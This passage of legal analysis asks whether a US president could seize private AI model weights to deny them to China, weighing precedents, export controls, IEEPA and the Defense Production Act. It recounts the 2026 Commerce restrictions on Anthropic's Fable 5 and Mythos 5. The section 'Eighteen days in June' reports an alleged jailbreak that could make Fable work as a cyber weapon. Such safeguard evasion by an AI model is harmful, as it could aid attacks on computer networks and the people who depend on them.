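Even if Thomas is right, the theory gives the president only powers that the Constitution left unassigned, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Prakash and Ramsey accept this limit. They found that Washington neither claimed powers that the Constitution gave to another branch nor claimed that his role in foreign affairs let him make laws or spend money. *The Vesting Clauses and Foreign Affairs* (2023) applies the same division abroad as at home, where Congress legislates and the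 president executes.

Thomas's vote in *Zivotofsky* illustrates the limit. Menachem's parents had also asked for "Israel" on his consular report of birth, a document that certifies citizenship. Thomas thought Congress could not dictate what the passport said, because no clause of Article I gave it that power. But he would have enforced the law for the birth report, because the Constitution gives Congress power over naturalisation.

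Thomas also explained that when the states ratified the Constitution, "commerce" meant buying, selling and bartering, and transporting things for those purposes. Selling weights to a Chinese company easily fits that definition but stealing them does not, so the residual theory leaves a president more power to stop theft than to stop sales. He did not decide what happens when a residual power conflicts with one of Congress's listed powers.

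Claussen and Meyer (2026) argue in *Foreign Commerce Power* that the president has no independent power over foreign commerce, and that Congress's power prevails wherever trade and diplomacy overlap. They include export controls among the powers presidents now use that require a statute. Presidents from Washington to Madison left the rules on trade to Congress even during the Napoleonic Wars, when trade policy could decide whether the country went to war.

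In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, and the government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose them in peacetime. The concession doesn't settle whether a president has inherent power to ban exports, because the Court treated tariffs as taxes and stressed Congress's control over taxation. But a president who claimed that power would still have to reconcile it with the foreign commerce clause, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade with other countries.

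Thomas dissented in that case, arguing that power over foreign trade had belonged to the English Crown and that Congress can therefore delegate it to the president in very broad terms. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered, in a passage quoted by Reason (2026), that Article I does not divide Congress's powers into truly legislative ones and others that it may give away. Even if Thomas is right, his argument helps a president only when Congress has delegated the power by statute.

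The same dissent weighs against a president's power over private property. Thomas wrote that the government may not deprive people of life, liberty or property "on the basis of a rule (or a will) not enacted by the legislature". He cited a 1611 decision in which Chief Justice Edward Coke held that the king could not ban new buildings in London by proclamation. But Thomas regards importing goods as a privilege, which the government may restrict more freely. His distinction would favour a ban on transferring weights under a broad statute and weigh against seizing them without one.

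A president's lawyers could reply that Thomas was discussing general rules for private conduct, not an order to stop an imminent theft. They could also quote his view that the president has "primary responsibility", and the necessary power, to protect national security. But Thomas is an awkward authority for them to cite because, although he takes the broadest view of any justice on presidential power in foreign affairs, he has also written at length about who may take property within the United States.

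### The captain who obeyed his orders

The Court had long before considered a conflict between a trade law and a president's military orders. During an undeclared naval war with France in the late 1790s, Congress suspended trade with France, and an act of February 1799 let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams ordered the navy to seize ships sailing from French ports as well.

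On December 2, 1799, Captain George Little of the frigate *Boston* captured the *Flying Fish* on its way from Jérémie, a port in the French colony that is now Haiti, to the Danish island of St. Thomas. The ship turned out to be Danish. A trial judge ordered its return but refused to award damages, because Little had good reason to think it was American. An appeals court disagreed, because the *Flying Fish* had sailed from a French port and the act would not have allowed its capture even if it had been American.

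In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Captain Little had to pay damages for seizing a ship on President Adams's orders, because Congress had specified which ships the navy could seize and so had excluded the others. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had at first been inclined to excuse an officer who obeyed his instructions. He also thought Adams's rule would have worked better than Congress's, since a captain bound for France could easily pretend to be going elsewhere.

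The president in *Little* was in nearly the same position as one whose statutes let him stop weights from leaving the country but do not address taking them from their owner. Seizing the weights might be a more effective way to keep them from China, just as stopping ships in both directions was a more effective way to cut off France, but under *Little* that would not be enough to make the seizure lawful. The case is also hard to dismiss as a domestic precedent, because it involved real hostilities and a president commanding his own navy.

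Marshall suggested, however, that if Congress had not specified which ships to seize, Adams might have been able to order on his own authority the seizure of American ships engaged in the illegal trade. A president could therefore argue that an export law was not meant to list every permitted measure. The argument would depend on the details of the law, and it would be easier to make if the weights were about to leave the country unlawfully than if the developer had done nothing wrong.

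An official who seized weights today would probably not be held personally liable, as Little was. The Supreme Court noted in *Butz v. Economou* (1978) that early courts held officers strictly liable when they exceeded their statutory authority, but modern law gives officials much more protection. A developer would want a court order returning its model more than damages from the official.

### The TikTok letters

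The executive branch made a much bolder claim in 2025. Congress had passed a law in 2024 requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, and the Supreme Court had upheld the law. On his first day back in office, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it. Apple and Google later restored the app to their stores, although the law exposed them to fines of up to $5,000 per user for carrying it.

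Attorney General Pam Bondi explained the legal basis in April 5 letters to technology companies, which the government released that July after lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act. In the letters, collected as the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), Bondi said Article II makes the president responsible for national security and foreign policy. Trump had determined that a sudden TikTok shutdown would interfere with those duties. Bondi therefore concluded that the act, correctly interpreted, does not intrude on the president's "core" powers over national security and foreign affairs.

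Bondi therefore concluded that companies serving TikTok during the periods Trump had named were not breaking the law. She also told Apple and Google that the United States was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for that conduct.

Bondi's words can be read as a modest claim about interpretation. Courts sometimes choose the reading of a law that avoids a constitutional problem, and Trump was trying to arrange a sale that needed China's approval. But *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) points out that judges do this only when a law is ambiguous. Congress had allowed one extension of up to 90 days, tied to progress on a sale, which leaves little room for an unwritten exception whenever the president wants more time. The paper adds that the law regulates foreign commerce, and that *Zivotofsky* protected only the president's recognition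 power.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who served in the Justice Department under George W. Bush, called the letters "maybe the broadest" assertion of executive power he had ever seen. In *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct*, published in Executive Functions, he objected that Bondi never explained how protecting Americans from Chinese control of an app burdened the president. Her reasoning would apply to hundreds of statutes that touch on security or foreign relations.

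The assurance that the companies had done nothing unlawful troubled Goldsmith most. English kings once claimed a "dispensing power" to excuse favoured subjects from the law, but England abolished it in the late seventeenth century. The Supreme Court rejected a presidential version in *Kendall v. United States* (1838). Presidents do have discretion over which cases to bring, and Barack Obama used it to shield some immigrants from deportation. But his administration said that it could revoke the protection and did not claim that the protection made the immigrants' presence lawful, as Savage reported in *Trump Claims Sweeping Power to Nullify Laws, Letters on TikTok Ban Show* for The New York Times.

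The letters are hard to challenge in court because a plaintiff must show an injury, and a company that benefits from non-enforcement has none. Tony Tan, a software engineer who had obtained many of the letters, sued Google's parent company for board notes and other records about the decision to restore TikTok. Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban* identifies him as a Google shareholder. A judge could decide which records Tan may see without ruling on the president's power.

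A developer whose weights the government had taken would not have this difficulty. It could go to court the next morning, as the steel companies did, and the government would have to defend its theory before a judge.

The TikTok episode also shows that the theory would not reliably keep technology from an adversary. Trump relied on his foreign affairs power to keep a Chinese-owned app running despite a law Congress passed to protect Americans from China. A theory that lets a president override a statute to seize model weights would also let another president override a statute that bars their sale to China.

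### What an exclusive power over weights would require

To override Congress on seizing weights, a president would have to show that Article II gives him the power to take them and that Article I gives Congress no say. If the danger is a sale abroad, Congress's power over foreign commerce almost entirely defeats that claim. If the danger is theft, the president could rely on his role as commander in chief and on the practice of repelling sudden attacks, which Thomas counted among the residual powers. But Congress has military powers too, including the power over captures, which decided the 1814 British timber case. Congress may also pass laws for carrying out the president's own powers, though Thomas and Scalia disagreed about whether such laws can bind an unwilling president.

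History would be an even greater obstacle. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, Justice Kennedy relied on evidence that Congress had left recognition of foreign governments to presidents and that its members had at times denied it could do otherwise, as Senator Javits did over Taiwan. Presidents have no similar practice of controlling model weights that Congress could have accepted, and the seizure laws Justice Frankfurter cited in the steel case show Congress setting the terms for seizures itself.

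The practical argument for letting the president alone recognize foreign governments doesn't apply well to model weights either. Other countries need to know which governments the United States accepts, and two official answers would cause trouble. They have no similar need for a single American custodian of model weights. Speed and secrecy are better arguments, but they mostly justify acting before Congress can, and they don't justify overriding a decision Congress has already made.

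Ownership also matters. The president won control over a statement by his own officials in a document that, as Scalia noted, remains the property of the United States, whereas weights usually belong to a private company.

The president's strongest remaining argument for overriding Congress applies to a theft in progress. If Congress tried to forbid the president from interrupting a foreign attack on an American network, a court might well hold that Congress had gone too far, since nobody else could respond in time. But the president's exclusive power would extend only to stopping the attack. Once federal officers had shut the hackers out, Congress could still decide who should hold the weights.

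## What has Congress already decided about keeping AI models from adversaries?

Congress has given the executive broad power to stop an American company from sending model weights to China, but no statute clearly lets a president take the weights from the company. Most of the power to stop transfers comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the act to restrict two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide but kept the weights.

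A president who seized weights would therefore face the argument that defeated Truman, which was that Congress had already chosen other means. The president's lawyers would answer that Congress chose those means to control sales and other deliberate transfers, and did not decide what to do when a foreign state is about to steal an American company's model.

### Licences and letters

ECRA allows the Commerce Department to require a licence for exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. Emailing a controlled file to Shanghai counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, unless the person is a lawful permanent resident. A wilful violation can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

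Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security usually controls a technology by publishing a rule. It can also require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A president worried about one model could therefore have a transfer ban in force within a day.

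ECRA also lets Commerce inspect, search, detain and seize items subject to the controls in order to enforce them. If someone were about to fly to Beijing with a controlled weight file on a drive, officers could take the drive at the airport, and the president would be acting with Congress's approval.

A president might try to stretch this clause further by having Commerce send a developer a letter that makes its weights a controlled item, then having officers seize them. The wording arguably allows this, since it doesn't clearly require an unlawful export to be under way. But the same reading would let the government take any controlled machine tool from any American factory, even if the owner had no plans to export it. A court would probably reject that reading under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for executive measures of vast economic or political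 importance.

Export controls have little effect on weights that have already been published, because the regulations exempt technology that is freely available to the public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

### The control that nobody enforced

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security added some AI model weights to the list of controlled technologies. The new entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it required a licence for exports anywhere in the world and also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

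The entry also restricted the computing power that some cloud companies could rent to Chinese customers developing AI. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that officials would presume that certain rentals led to an unlawful export of a controlled model.

Entry 4E091 was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with chips. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the deletions.

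The entry was still in the regulations, unenforced, when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. Congress had no part in creating or removing it, so its history is weak evidence of what Congress wants, but it shows that the executive can control weights without a new law. If a president justified seizing weights by saying nothing milder was available, a judge could ask why the administration had deleted a milder control it already had.

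### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June 2026. Mythos 5 is the same model without some of the safeguards, and the company planned to offer it only to selected institutions for cybersecurity work.

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, describes a letter that Anthropic received from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 12. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either of two of its models anywhere in the world, and that it risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

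The letter cited the section of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technologies and a regulation on exports for military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of the regulation odd, because Lutnick had restricted access for foreign nationals of every country and had not identified any military-intelligence use.

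Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, lost access too.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about what had gone wrong. Rozenshtein summarises the government's version, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a partner that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused.

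Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all releases of frontier models.

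The public evidence doesn't show who was right. Anthropic later agreed to make Fable block more cybersecurity tasks, which could mean the government had found a real weakness or just that Anthropic wanted its product back on sale. The government also had a motive other than security, since the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

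The dispute was about what foreign users could get the models to do. Neither side claimed that anyone had stolen the weights or was about to.

On June 26 Lutnick partly relented, writing that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approval also covered those organisations' foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms.

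He withdrew all the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that by then Anthropic had agreed, besides the stricter safeguards, to give the government access to future models before release, share information about jailbreaks, and set aside resources for joint research.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Anthropic itself did not sue. Legion, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, relied on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the authority granted by ECRA and IEEPA, the emergency-powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech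 sues US* (2026).

Legion would have had trouble winning. ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that officials went beyond the act or violated the Constitution. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the question was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion dropped the case once the models came back, before any judge had answered that question.

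House members had also asked Commerce for its legal basis. In *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that Congress prescribed for identifying emerging technologies. If it had not, the interim-controls section might not have supported the order.

The episode lasted 18 days, and at least some members of Congress questioned it, so it adds almost nothing to the historical gloss a later president would need. It does show what the executive relies on to act quickly. Lutnick cited a statute and a regulation instead of the president's foreign-affairs power. Administrations often cite a statute out of caution, so his choice isn't an admission that the president lacked inherent power, but opponents of a seizure would mention it.

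### Why weights fit the law better than answers do

Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls, because they are the technology itself. If an American company sends its weights to Beijing, it has exported technology, much as if it had sent the blueprints for an engine.

Access over the internet is different because the user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the servers. The Harvard essay argues that such access is probably not a "release" of the technology, which a deemed export requires. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone isn't a release. It has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations.

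Commerce's best reply is probably that access to a model might eventually transfer much of what its weights can do, through distillation. But the regulations already address a similar problem in ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which computers run. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet giving object code to a foreign national inside the United States is not a deemed export. The essay argues that if the possibility of laboriously reconstructing source code doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make giving access to a model a release either.

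Rozenshtein suggests another argument the government could make. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that explained how to build a controlled cyber weapon might itself be an export. This theory is more plausible, but it covers only dangerous answers. To justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers. And Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, with no mention of particular answers.

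In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Two weeks later, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act because foreign customers could still rent chips that they could not buy (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

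Commerce has since dealt with part of the problem by regulation. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. But the rule controls chips, so it doesn't settle whether a conversation with an American model is an export.

A president who wanted to keep weights in the country would therefore have a stronger statutory basis than Lutnick had in June, because the bureau would only have to forbid the transfer of a file. That weakens the case for a seizure, since it is harder to justify a power Congress did not grant when the power it did grant is easy to use.

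### Promises from the companies

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. As Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced cyber capabilities. Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, subject to protections that include cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.

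The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump could not have created such a requirement in this order, because he cited no statute that would support one. That seems right. The disclaimer gives developers little protection against seizure, because it applies only to one section of the order and a president can revoke it.

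The June letter also made the framework look less voluntary. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that every such request now comes with the threat of export controls. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

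On September 29, 2026, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and could well cover how companies guard their weights. A company's promise to accept audits doesn't give the president power to take its property. However, a company could agree to government custody in a future deal, and a president would then have little need to rely on the Constitution.

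### Emergency powers over foreign property

A president could try to use IEEPA, the law Carter used to freeze Iran's assets, against distillation by barring American companies from serving named Chinese AI companies. The Treasury already uses IEEPA to bar American companies from providing some cloud services to Russia, according to the Harvard essay.

An American developer's weights are harder to reach, because the act lets a president block only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A president's best precedent is probably *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), in which a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of an Illinois charity. The charity was an American corporation, but the court held that a foreign beneficial interest in its assets was enough. A president might therefore claim that foreign shareholders have an interest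 in an AI developer's weights.

That would be a considerable stretch. The charity held money that it was supposed to spend on people abroad, whereas a developer runs its model for its own profit, and its shareholders own shares in the company, not the company's property. If a few foreign investors were enough, a president could freeze the property of nearly every large American company. The Supreme Court recently held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, which makes such a broad reading even less likely to succeed.

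In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, Congress added to IEEPA a power to confiscate property permanently. It applies only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals, and the property must belong to a foreign person, organisation or country that took part. A president could perhaps use it to take a server in Virginia that belonged to the hackers, if a court accepted that their break-in was an attack, but it would not let him take the victim's weights.

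The act also exempts "informational materials", which include publications, films and news feeds. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Legion raised the exemption in 2026 for Fable. An AI model's answers look like informational material, since people read them. A weight file is less obviously so, because nobody can read it and it is mainly used to run a machine. The exemption also doesn't cover exports that other laws control for certain security purposes, so it may protect weights less than it protects answers.

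### The Defense Production Act and Anthropic

A dispute in February 2026 tested how far the government could go in demanding a model from its developer. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

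The DPA is a Korean War statute. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the powers it gives the government. The government can put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders, and routinely does. It can also require a company to accept a contract, and it can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions the president considers appropriate for national defence. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper and aluminium.

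Rozenshtein thought the government had a respectable argument for demanding Claude without the contractual restrictions, because the model would stay the same and only the terms would change. An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge, has argued that if Congress had wanted the Defense Production Act to force companies to supply products they don't ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly.

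Baker's point also matters for weights. Companies like Anthropic ordinarily sell access to a model and keep the weights, so an order to deliver the file would look like a demand for a product they don't offer. Such an order would also do little to keep the model from China. If the company handed over a copy and kept the original, a thief could steal the weights from either the company or the government. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the talks failed (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

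The allocation power is more promising for a president. The government could try to allocate a model's services only to approved customers, or reserve the data centre that runs the model for defence work. It would argue that the president's power to allocate "upon such conditions" as he or she chooses covers security conditions, such as keeping the weights in a protected building. Strict enough conditions might come close to custody. But the power lets a president direct how a company distributes what it has, and a court might hesitate to read it as a power to take the company's product, especially since Congress once gave presidents a separate power to do that.

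The original Defense Production Act included a title that let the president requisition property, which Truman did not use. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let that title expire in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court's decision in the steel case, while renewing the priority powers. Congress also let the act's price and wage controls lapse, so it may have been winding down the wartime economy, but it has not restored the requisition power in the more than 70 years since.

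Even the surviving powers are temporary. Congress let most of them lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 and eventually extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that proposed extending them for another five years. For any order issued after September 30, 2026, the government would first have to show that Congress had renewed the power it was using.

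Foreign-investment review is also part of the DPA, but it has no expiry date and stayed in force during the 2025 lapse, as Inside Government Contracts notes. It lets the president block or undo a foreign purchase of an American business on security grounds, and covers some smaller investments in companies that hold sensitive technology. If a struggling AI developer tried to sell itself to a Chinese buyer, the president could stop the deal without seizing the weights.

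### Patents and stolen secrets

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is relevant to model weights because it lets the government restrict privately owned information developed without public money. When an inventor applies for a patent, defence agencies can review the application. If they conclude that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order normally lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it. The inventor keeps the invention and can claim compensation for damage the order causes.

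Developers are unlikely to put weights in a patent application. They might apply for a patent on a training method, and a secrecy order could then keep that method from China. But the Invention Secrecy Act restricts disclosure and does not give the government possession of the invention, so by analogy it supports a ban on transferring weights more than it supports seizing them.

Congress has relied mainly on criminal law to address theft. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes people who steal trade secrets, with longer sentences for those who mean to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors can struggle to prove that intent, as they did in the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whose conviction was partly overturned. They also have little hope of arresting hackers who stay in China. The attorney general can seek a civil injunction, but someone in Beijing can ignore it.

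Congress did provide for seizure in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. In extraordinary circumstances, a company whose secrets have been stolen can ask a judge to order the seizure of property that a thief might use to spread them. The judge need not warn the thief first. Federal officers carry out the order, the court keeps what they take, and a hearing must follow within seven days. This is useful if stolen weights are on a rented server in the United States. But the owner stays in control, because only the owner can request the order and the officers take property from the suspected thief.

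### Has Congress forbidden a seizure or just left it out?

Opponents of a seizure would say that Congress has repeatedly considered when the government may take property for security reasons and has attached conditions each time.

| Statute | Whose property the government may take | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act (1948) | Manufacturers' plants | The manufacturer refused or failed to fill a compulsory military order |
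| Defense Production Act, requisition title (1950) | Owners of property needed for defence | Expired in 1953 |
| Atomic Energy Act (1954) | Holders of nuclear material | Congress has declared war or a national emergency |
| IEEPA, confiscation clause (2001) | Foreigners who took part in an attack or hostilities | The country is in armed hostilities or has been attacked |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | Suspected thieves of trade secrets | A judge orders it at the owner's request |
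| ECRA (2018) | Owners of export-controlled items | Officers are enforcing export controls |

The Atomic Energy Act is the most informative row in the table. Nuclear weapons material is at least as dangerous in an adversary's hands as a model that can break into computer networks. Congress let companies hold this material under licence and expressly allowed the government to recapture it, with compensation, but only after Congress itself had declared war or an emergency. If presidents could take dangerous technology on their own authority, Congress would have had little reason to require that declaration.

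This argument applies Justice Frankfurter's reasoning from the steel case to model weights, and it would put a president who seized them in Jackson's lowest category. *Little v. Barreme* supports the same conclusion.

The president's lawyers can fairly respond that none of these statutes deals with a foreign state that is about to steal an American company's weights. The export laws regulate what an owner sends abroad, and the victim of a theft doesn't choose to send anything. Criminal law mostly applies after the theft. The Defend Trade Secrets Act helps an owner recover a secret from a thief the courts can reach. In November 2026, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still urged Washington to treat the security of AI companies as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision, which suggests that Congress had not yet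 done so.

Congress can also declare a set of procedures exclusive, as it did in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 for domestic electronic surveillance conducted for intelligence purposes. ECRA has no similar clause about protecting technology. The lawyers would add that the Supreme Court in *Dames & Moore* treated closely related statutes as a possible invitation to presidential action, and that several of these laws show Congress wanted to keep sensitive technology from hostile states.

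Opponents also can't easily rely on bills that are still waiting for a vote. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) describes four bills on export controls and foreign espionage that two senators introduced in August 2026, and the Center for American Progress mentions a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. A pending bill may show that some members think the president lacks a power, or only that they want clearer rules, but it doesn't show that Congress has refused anything. The House's rejection of a seizure amendment in 1947 was much better evidence because members had voted on the question.

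The answer probably depends on what the president fears. If the danger is that the owner will sell, license or share the weights, Congress has provided licences, company-specific letters, criminal penalties and a way to stop foreign takeovers. A president who seized the weights anyway would be acting roughly as Truman did, and a court should put the seizure in the lowest category. A president could argue that a particular owner was certain to disobey, but ECRA would let officers stop the unlawful export.

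If the danger is theft, Congress has said much less, and a court could reasonably find that it has not addressed a seizure lasting a few hours or days. That argument weakens the longer the government keeps the weights. Congress has left the general requisition power lapsed for more than 70 years, and it did not give the government general custody even of nuclear material that companies hold. It has also told the Pentagon to draw up a security framework for AI contractors, which suggests that it has so far preferred to make companies protect their own models.

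## Do courts defer more when the aim is to deny technology to an adversary?

American judges defer more to presidents when a measure aims to keep a hostile state from growing stronger, but mostly on questions of fact. They usually accept the government's account of what China is doing or might do. They defer less on what a statute means, and very little on whether the president has the power he claims.

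A president who seized weights to stop a theft would want deference on all three. Congress has passed no law that clearly covers such a seizure, so his lawyers would ask the judge to resolve the doubt in his favour because the adversary is China.

### Denying a rival and protecting an industry

The best academic support for that request comes from Evans (2026), in *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions and Security*. Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, sorts security restraints on trade and investment by their purpose. Denial measures (Category I in the article) aim to stop an adversary from growing stronger, typically by keeping dangerous information from it. Industrial measures (Category II) aim to stop the United States from growing weaker, for instance by protecting its steel industry. Evans wants courts to defer heavily to denial measures and to review industrial measures about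 as closely as they review ordinary economic regulation.

Evans gives four reasons for trusting the president more when the aim is to deny technology to an adversary. The harm happens as soon as a deal closes or the information leaves the company, so an outright ban may be the only remedy. The president may have secret intelligence that he can't show a court. Judges are badly placed to decide how much economic growth to give up for safety, because that is a political choice. Finally, a president who holds back an adversary is acting as commander in chief, which Evans thinks puts him on "firmer constitutional footing".

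Measures to protect American industrial capacity are harder to justify. The government has to predict that a deal will reduce that capacity, that neither the market nor emergency action will make up the loss, and that the capacity will matter in a future conflict. The evidence is public, so the president knows little that a judge could not learn. Foreign competitors also can't vote, and domestic companies have an obvious interest in calling them security threats.

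Evans's examples are mostly corporate deals. In 1990 the government made a Chinese-controlled company sell MAMCO Manufacturing, a Seattle maker of aircraft parts, because it feared that China would learn how to build jet engines. In 2019 it ordered the Chinese owner of the gay dating app Grindr to sell, because the app held private messages and health details that China could use against American officials. Evans thinks judges should defer to both orders. But when President Biden stopped Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel in January 2025, nobody claimed that the deal would strengthen an adversary, and Evans thinks a court should have thrown out that order.

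Many measures have both purposes, so Evans proposes a sliding scale of deference. For a pure denial measure, judges would be as lenient as the Supreme Court was in *Dames & Moore*, the Iran hostage case. They would intervene only if the measure had nothing to do with its stated aim, went far beyond the statute or raised a major constitutional problem. Evans would give this deference even to measures no president has tried before, but admits there is no consensus for it.

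Taking custody of weights to keep Chinese hackers from stealing them fits the denial category well. Nobody can take back a copied file, the evidence would probably be secret, and the order would not shield any American company from competition. Truman's steel seizure is closer to the industrial end of the scale, because he wanted to keep American mills producing. Evans therefore gives a modern president a principled reason to ask for more deference than Truman received.

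But Evans is writing about measures taken under statutes, and accepts that the constitutional authority to restrict trade and investment belongs to Congress. Evans classes the 2025 tariffs on China as denial and gives them the highest deference, but still concludes that they were unlawful because the statute President Trump cited did not authorise tariffs. By the same reasoning, the aim of keeping model weights from an adversary would not help a president if no statute let him seize them.

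All three companies in these examples also had a foreign owner or buyer. The government forced a Chinese company to sell MAMCO and took nothing from an American company. The argument that the harm is immediate and irreversible supports stopping a transfer, but it supports taking weights from an American owner only if no milder measure would prevent their theft.

The denial category may also be too broad, because a president can claim that almost any measure that hurts China keeps it from growing stronger. Evans explains the China tariffs as a response to industrial espionage and unfair trade, but the executive order Evans cites for them was about illegal drugs, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted when it ruled on the tariffs.

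### Domestic policy presented as foreign affairs

*Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a June 2026 Note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that presidents have learned to describe domestic economic policy as foreign affairs because they expect judges to defer to it. In the Note's account, they promise the public factories and jobs, but defend the policy in court as a matter of national security.

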